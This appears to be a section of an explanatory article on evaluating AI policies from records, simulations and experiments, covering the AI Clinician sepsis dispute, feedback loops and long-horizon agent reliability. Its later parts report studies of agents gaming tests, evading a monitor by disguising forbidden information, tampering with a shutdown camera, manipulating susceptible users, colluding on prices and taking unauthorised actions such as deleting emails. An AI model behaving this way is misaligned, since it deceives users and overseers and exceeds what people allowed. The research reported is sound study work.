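| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

With a million 20-step records, there is a 39% chance that none match, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one matches and that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is about 105%. The method is right on average only because rare, impossibly high estimates balance the frequent zeros.

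A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces some bias. If only one record matches, the estimated survival rate is 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient survived.

The problem is much smaller when the new policy resembles the old one. If past decision makers chose the new policy's action 90% of the time, about 12% of 20-step records match the new policy at every step. Records are therefore better suited to testing small changes than a policy that does something new.

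### Limits on any method

Could a cleverer method get more out of the same records? Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit for the case in which the developer assumes nothing about how different histories are related. Observations and actions come from finite lists, and the only reward arrives at the end. For a single record, the variance of any unbiased estimate is then at least

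$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}\left[w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2\right]$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of the record's first $k$ steps, with $w_0=1$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the new policy's expected return from the state that follows those steps, given everything before that state. With $n$ independent records, the bound is divided by $n$.

In the coin-toss example, the average squared weight doubles with every step and reaches 1,048,576 after 20 steps. If the patient has an even chance of survival, settled only at the end, the variance of survival is 0.25 and the bound is 262,144. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points then takes about 105 million records. Finding 100 perfect matches takes the same number, so no unbiased method can do better here than looking for matches.

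The bound does not cover biased methods, which can trade some accuracy on average for much less variance. *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) identifies another obstacle. The number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features and the records cover those features well.

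Methods that avoid this growth rely on stronger assumptions. The most useful is the Markov assumption that the recorded state contains all the relevant history. A developer can then build a 20-step run from different patients, using one patient's first step and another's second, as long as the states match. She needs enough examples of each action in each relevant state, rather than records that match all 20 steps.

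One family of methods uses this assumption to estimate how much more often the new policy would visit each state than the old one did. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines this ratio with an estimate of each state's value, and the result is accurate if either estimate is. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) develops related methods for policies that always take the same action in a given state.

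Jiang and Li's method starts from a model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided the old policy's probabilities are known, and it varies less when the model is good. In a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method was more accurate than importance sampling over 100 steps. Jiang and Li also tried a variant on a task based on real records of appeals to charity donors. Since nobody knew how the donors would have responded to a different policy, they fitted a simulator to the records and treated its results as the truth.

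Another assumption is harder to check. Rawat explains that the estimate can be treated as the effect of a new policy only if the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If a doctor gives more of a drug to patients who look sicker, and the records don't include how sick they looked, the drug will seem more dangerous than it is. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

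### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive care doctors often treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that had learned doses from hospital records.

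The researchers developed the system on 17,083 admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 others. For every four hours of a patient's stay, the system used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states. It then chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100. The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of performance on records set aside from the first hospital.

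On the second set of hospitals, the policy's median score, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

Taken literally, a score of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the test group died in hospital. Komorowski and his co-authors did not claim to have halved mortality, and they called for clinical trials. But they noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. It would therefore take strong evidence to show that adjusting two existing treatments could reduce deaths by this much.

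Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had shown a few months earlier, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), how weak such evidence can be. Their paper shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper and uses a similar policy trained on records from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had been treated exactly as the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

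One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above every other policy tested, because only untreated patients match that policy and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. The learned policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option with very few examples in the records.

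The finding about matching doses has a similar weakness. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the curves looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a patient whose dose is far above a low recommendation is more likely to die.

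How the researchers defined a state mattered too. In another test, Gottesman and his co-authors sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the learning method were the same.

### The dispute and the missing trial

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment in the AI Clinician paper's results. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to hard cases in which the system departs from the doctor's treatment, while the doctors' score includes all their patients' deaths. They also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients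 who had received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour periods. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within a single period. The period's summary may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and the system may learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines how long these periods should be.

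Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), objecting that Jeter's version used a different model and a small, unusually ill group of patients. They are right that that version's recommendation for one patient can't show what the original system would have recommended. They also explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, so they saw no sign that it benefited from the same bias.

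Komorowski and his co-authors replied that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, because the recommendations were usually not unheard of, but the score still depends on the patients whose treatment happened to match them. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only one record in 8,000 will match for three steps in a row.

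The reply also describes a check on the model of how patients change from one period to the next. In 2.5 million simulated stays, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. The fit is impressive, but the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the check doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely give. The claimed improvement depends on those predictions.

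Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and agreed that it needed testing on new patients. Imperial BRC (2018), the biomedical research centre behind the work, had already said the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. The protocol for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a passive evaluation. According to the trial directory Syfrah, this stage runs in "shadow mode" at two hospital trusts, meaning the doctors on duty do not see the system's recommendations. Such a study can show whether the software works on live data and how often it disagrees with doctors, but not what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses.

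A second study, XP2, does show the recommendations to doctors. Veeva, another trial directory, lists 64 participants at two sites, including both doctors and patients. According to MedPath, the researchers ask whether doctors agree with a suggested dose and would change their prescription because of it. The study is useful groundwork but far too small to measure an effect on survival.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of whether the AI Clinician saves lives. Eight years after it was published, its benefit is still an estimate from past records, though the lack of a trial does not mean that its policy is harmful. Such a lack is common in the field. The review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in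 Sepsis* reports that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment comes from past records.

### Simulated police patrols

Simulations let researchers study feedback loops that would be slow, harmful or impossible to test on people. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled a city that sends patrols where earlier patrols found crime. Fybish and Susnjak use the term "model feedback loop" for the general pattern, in which decisions based on earlier predictions determine which data the model learns from next. The same pattern occurs in lending, because a bank sees repayments only from people whose loans it approved.

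The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour, which makes future patrols there more likely. They learn nothing about the district they did not visit.

If both districts have the same crime rate, each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of the two districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols.

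For example, suppose the northern district has twice as much crime as the southern one and each starts with 10 balls. By the time the north has 1,000 balls, the south typically has about 100, and so gets 9% of patrols. When the north has 100,000, the south gets about 1%. If patrols were proportional to crime, the south would get a third.

Ensign et al. propose giving less weight to discoveries in districts the police were more likely to patrol. With two districts, a discovery in one adds a ball for that district with probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. The north's share of the balls then settles at two thirds, which matches its share of crime. Importance sampling makes the same correction by giving less weight to actions that the old policy took often.

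The runaway result depends on the police learning mainly from crimes that patrols discover. Ensign and co-authors found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it. Their basic model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented enough crime, the more heavily patrolled district would produce fewer discoveries, and the loop could correct itself.

### Hospital models that change their own records

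In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when hospitals retrain a model on data from patients whose care it has already influenced. They used records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions to two health systems. In the simulation, models predicted death or kidney injury, staff intervened in response to the alerts, and some patients did better as a result.

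After one round of retraining, the model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly left unflagged. When the researchers instead first trained it after a kidney-injury model was already in use, it lost 8% to 15%. Running the two models at the same time reduced each one's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

A model's success can spoil the data later used to retrain it. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients with a certain warning sign die, and a hospital's model flags these patients because their risk is above 20%. The flagged patients then receive extra care, which halves the deaths to 150. If the hospital retrains the model without recording who received the extra care, the model will estimate a 15% risk and stop flagging these patients, and deaths will return to 300.

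The size of the losses depends on how often staff act on an alert and how well their actions work. Vaid and his co-authors varied both, since hospitals rarely know either in advance. A hospital could correct for the extra care that alerts prompt by recording which patients received it, or by leaving some patients out of the scheme, though leaving patients out raises an ethical problem.

### Harmful predictions that look accurate

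While the hospital model looked worse because it had helped people, *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can also look better because it has harmed them. This can happen when doctors use a survival forecast to decide who gets treatment, but the patients with the worst outlook would benefit most from it.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. One year later, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second are alive. A model learns these rates correctly, and the hospital decides to treat only patients with at least a 50% chance of surviving the year. Without treatment, only 10 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive the year, so the policy would lead to 30 more deaths per 100 of these patients.

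| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. AUC rises because the policy has made the two groups more different. If the hospital checks only AUC, it will conclude that the model is working better.

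A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 10% survived. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model to predict 10%, which would make it accurate again and seem to confirm that treating these patients is pointless.

Van Amsterdam and his co-authors prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. A useful model should therefore lose calibration after deployment, but a harmful one will too. A hospital has to measure whether patients live longer when doctors use the model to tell which kind it has.

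### Recommenders that change preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict how a recommender would influence users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of past interactions to estimate users' preferences and how these change in response to what a recommender shows. The company could then test a new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

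Real preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested the method on artificial users whose preferences they knew. The model could estimate those preferences and how they would change under new recommenders. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement had an incentive to move users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising them for moving preferences outside a range defined as safe avoided this while still producing engagement.

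One possible definition of safe changes in a user's tastes is those that would have happened without the recommender. Nobody has records of those changes, so the company has to estimate them from people who were using some recommender all along. The results also depend on the rule the researchers chose for how preferences change. The results show that the method can work if real users follow a rule the model can learn, which is a substantial condition.

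### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

In the earlier simulations, the system's surroundings did not learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms, both learning, that each used Q-learning to set a price in every round. Both could see the prices from the previous round, but they could not communicate, and each sought only its own profit.

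The algorithms usually learned to charge more than competing firms would. With two firms, profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. That figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. The algorithms had in effect learned to collude, because this response makes undercutting unprofitable.

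A test of either algorithm against a fixed competitor would not have revealed this. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market to learn, conditions that few real firms could provide. The result also depends on how the algorithms learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when the algorithms also learned from what they would have earned at other prices.

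Language models weaken the objection about time, because they start with general knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such models set prices in a simulated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Finding out whether the same thing happens in real markets requires data from real firms.

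### What a simulator leaves out

Rawat lists the need for accurate simulators among the main constraints on reinforcement learning. Small errors in a simulator matter more when a developer uses it to choose a policy than when she uses it to describe an existing one. Suppose that 25 treatments are equally good, but the simulator's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the treatment with the highest estimate will look about 20 points better than it is, because its estimate has the largest upward error.

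Gottesman and his co-authors saw this kind of optimism in their sepsis model. On their scale, a patient who survived after a stay of average length was worth about 50 points. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would have required every patient to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. A policy that makes a sequence of decisions can exploit such errors repeatedly, since each action can lead it further into states that the simulator describes badly.

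A simulator also contains only the reactions that its designers included or that the data revealed. The AI Clinician's simulation has patients who respond to doses, but no doctors who follow some recommendations and ignore others. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines less direct ways that advice can affect treatment. Researchers can vary the assumptions they know about, as Vaid and his co-authors did with how often staff act on an alert. But if nurses start ignoring alerts after a month of false alarms, the simulation will include this only if someone thought of it beforehand.

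## Controlled experiments on agents that act over many steps

Experiments can fill some of the gaps that past records and simulators leave. In a laboratory, researchers can run a real agent, change one thing about its task or training, and measure the effect. Recent experiments mostly use agents built on language models, because their tasks are easy to lengthen, repeat and alter partway through.

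### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

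In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models could easily look up numbers or add two numbers, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a running total.

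Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the model's input was getting longer, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and his co-authors rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Zhao later proposed a similar test for whether errors compound within a task.

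Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though this loss almost disappeared in very large models. Models also became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the history, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a list full of mistakes may be another mistake. The model therefore seems to be copying the mistakes in its own history, whereas a behaviour-cloned car makes more errors near the edge of the road because it had no training examples from there.

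"Thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The training may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, or they may have benefited because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Deleting old turns also helped non-thinking models, although this only works when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors.

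Thinking also let models do many more additions in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not add up more than six words at that accuracy.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success, if the error rate is constant |
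|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 5 |

The last column is calculated from the constant-error formula, not measured. GPT-5's result can't be compared directly with the 15 turns of Qwen3-32B, because GPT-5 received the whole list at once and did not have to carry a total from one turn to the next. A network could also, in principle, add up a list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that thinking helped a great deal.

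Adding up the values of five-letter words is an artificial task, so the researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on the third. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which step in a realistic task was the mistake.

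### What goes wrong in longer tasks

A follow-up by Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of a task separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without thinking, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each one, it had to write the record's number in the sequence, add two figures, and say whether the record had appeared before. It never miscounted in 20 runs, but its rate of first errors in recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

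Serval then changed a single answer in the history so that the count was ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20. The error was easy to repair with outside help, but the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and few real tasks include one.

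The model also lost count in every run when a block of irrelevant prose preceded each record, and when it was given a list of the records already seen, which might have been expected to help. These results come from one author and a small model from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would lose count. But they show that a component can work without error for 400 steps and then fail because someone added text for another purpose.

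More recent models have been tested on longer and more realistic tasks. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents carry out a data analysis over many turns, each building on earlier results. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group was cascade errors, in which the agent handles the current turn correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result, while forgetting was less common.

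A cascade error is a different problem from self-conditioning, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. If an agent accidentally drops a tenth of the customers from a table in its third step, every later figure will be wrong even if the agent makes no further mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern, and adds that as tasks get longer, agents increasingly make small local fixes instead of checking the assumptions behind their work.

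The newest models still do worse on tasks with more steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one group of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell considerably less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Such tools, called harnesses, run the agent's commands and manage its memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, repeatedly finds that the harness limits how long a task an agent can finish, often more than the model does. A developer who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another is therefore deploying a different agent from the one tested.

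These comparisons are weaker than Sinha's, because a scene with 13 stages may be harder than one with five for reasons other than length. But extra reasoning does not always make up for the difficulty of judging distant consequences. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives models choices from the middle of long tasks, where only the later work shows which option was better. On average, accuracy fell as the relevant consequences moved further away. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed its accuracy by −0.2 percentage points. Reasoning helped much more with long addition, where the model had all the information it needed, than with these choices, where the deciding evidence did not exist yet.

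### Reliability and inconsistency

An average success rate hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this along with eleven other aspects of reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

Two agents can each succeed half the time overall but differ in consistency. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a consistency of 0. An employer could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work.

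The other measures cover whether an agent copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Rabanser and his co-authors leave harm out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over about two years, accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. The overall score depends on how they weighted its parts. For instance, an agent loses points for taking a different route to the same answer, which may not be a fault in creative work.

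Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of errors remain. They divided each model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A much better agent can have higher incoherence. If an agent's program fails a particular test in every attempt, its error on that test is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If another agent's program passes the same test in 90% of attempts, its incoherence is 0.9, because its remaining failures are almost entirely unpredictable.

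Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this rise. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same task, and found that longer attempts were more incoherent even though their success rates were similar. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

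They predict from this that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken the arguments about long-term planning agents, because those arguments assume a system that keeps to one aim over many steps. But the evidence for the prediction is indirect. The models tested date from 2025, and incoherence may have made the attempts longer, rather than length causing the incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, which is consistent with this explanation.

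Unpredictable errors are easier to deal with when an agent can try again. For example, a developer can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. Making several attempts and then averaging them or choosing one doesn't work if each attempt sends a payment or deletes a file.

### Training with a shorter horizon

The experiments so far changed the length of the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind changed how far ahead the training looked. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent an agent from learning a plan in which an early step makes a later score easier to get dishonestly. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

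$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_t+A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the current step and $A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the restrain-or-push service, a short-sighted system pushes because that earns 3 now instead of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overseer who understands that users get worn out would add 18 for restraining and 9 for pushing. The totals are then 20 and 12, the same as in the full calculation, so the system restrains. Her forecast can be inaccurate as long as it favours restraint by more than 1. An overseer who doesn't know that users get worn out will add the same amount for both actions, and the system will push.

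In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write easy tests. Its recorded score went up, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the recorded score was lower but the programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

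The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained in the ordinary way stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because its rewrites conveyed that information in disguised form. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

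The third was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera was supposed to end the task after one block. The agent could score twice by interfering with the camera, and the second point would offset the penalty for 100 extra steps. An agent trained to look one step ahead never learned to interfere, but longer training horizons made interference more likely. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, an agent with a very short horizon could fail to finish the task, and an intermediate horizon worked best.

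MONA limits how well an agent can perform. An agent trained this way learns long plans only if the overseer can see the point of each step, so it may never find a good plan that looks odd. Farquhar and his co-authors mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and that MONA would probably not have produced. They don't recommend the method for current systems and think better monitoring is enough for them.

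MONA also stops working if the overseer's approval depends on how the task turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer based its rating on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the agent soon learned to pass nationality to the copy. A company might undo MONA's benefit in a similar way if it trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the best long-run results, since this kind of selection brought back long-term incentives in Krueger's experiments.

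The team that invented the method ran all three experiments. Two have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. In the loan task they once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. The model seems to have avoided the subject even before training, so the ordinary agent's disguise is not good evidence that monitoring trains agents to hide things. The comparison between the two training methods is still valid because both agents faced the same monitor.

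### Learning from users' approval

MONA does not prevent an unwanted action that earns its reward immediately, such as flattering someone who is about to rate the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easier to manipulate than others. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so raised their ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

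Manipulation that affects only a small share of users is hard to catch with spot checks. If 2% of users receive different treatment, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

The models are old and the users were simulated by other language models, so the 2% figure does not measure how many real people are susceptible. The incentive still applies to real users, because training a system on approval from individual users does not reward it for treating everyone alike. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered its users too much.

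Researchers have since disagreed about the remedy. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a 2025 study by Liang and others proposes showing the rater a simulation of what the advice would lead to before she rates it, which should make empty flattery less effective. Farquhar and colleagues object that ratings based on outcomes bring back the incentive for longer schemes, as in their own loan experiment. Both may be right. Rating after the outcome instead of before it shifts the reward from advice that looks good to advice that produces a good-looking outcome, so the better choice depends on whether the rater is worse at judging advice or outcomes.

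### Agents that update themselves

In these experiments, a developer controlled the training and could stop it. Many agents now also learn from their own work, by saving notes or writing tools for later use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it "misevolution" when this learning makes an agent worse in unintended ways. The study examined four things an agent can change about itself: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and how it organises its work. It found problems in all four, including in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they accumulated memories, and some wrote tools with security flaws and kept reusing them.

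This can happen without an attacker. An agent that remembers which responses earned good results will tend to repeat them, including shortcuts that worked by luck if the record doesn't include what was wrong with them. This is the self-conditioning effect on a longer timescale, with the bad example remaining after the conversation ends. The experiments show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in use, where a developer may review or clear the memory.

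*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, had frontier models play a survival game in which supplies, equipment and buildings persist and earlier choices limit later ones. Agents can write programs that keep running between calls to the model, and revise them when something goes wrong. Stronger agents relied more and more on such programs, while weaker ones mostly gave one command at a time. Most agents managed to feed themselves and make basic equipment, but had much more trouble with building and trade. The game measures progress but does not test whether programs become less safe as agents revise them. All the agents share one world, so each one's results depend partly on what its rivals do.

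### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can finish a task without errors and still do something the user never agreed to. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured how often this happens. Their paper, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent makes its suggestions but has already deleted several emails. Nothing important was lost, so a test that checks only for harm would record a success.

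Zhang and her co-authors collected 44 real cases of this kind and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the user's permission. The software did not block those actions, and every task could be completed without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in all.

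Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, almost the same as the overall rate.

| Comparison | Share of runs exceeding authority |
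|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Action directly harmful or not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The third is more surprising, since agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted text to mislead them. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to resist planted instructions and have paid less attention to everyday overreach.

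The theorems about mentors support asking the user, and agents that asked exceeded their authority less often. But the researchers did not randomly assign which agents would ask, and a more cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also replied every time and refused any proposal that went too far, whereas a real user may be unavailable, or may approve requests without reading them after receiving many in a day.

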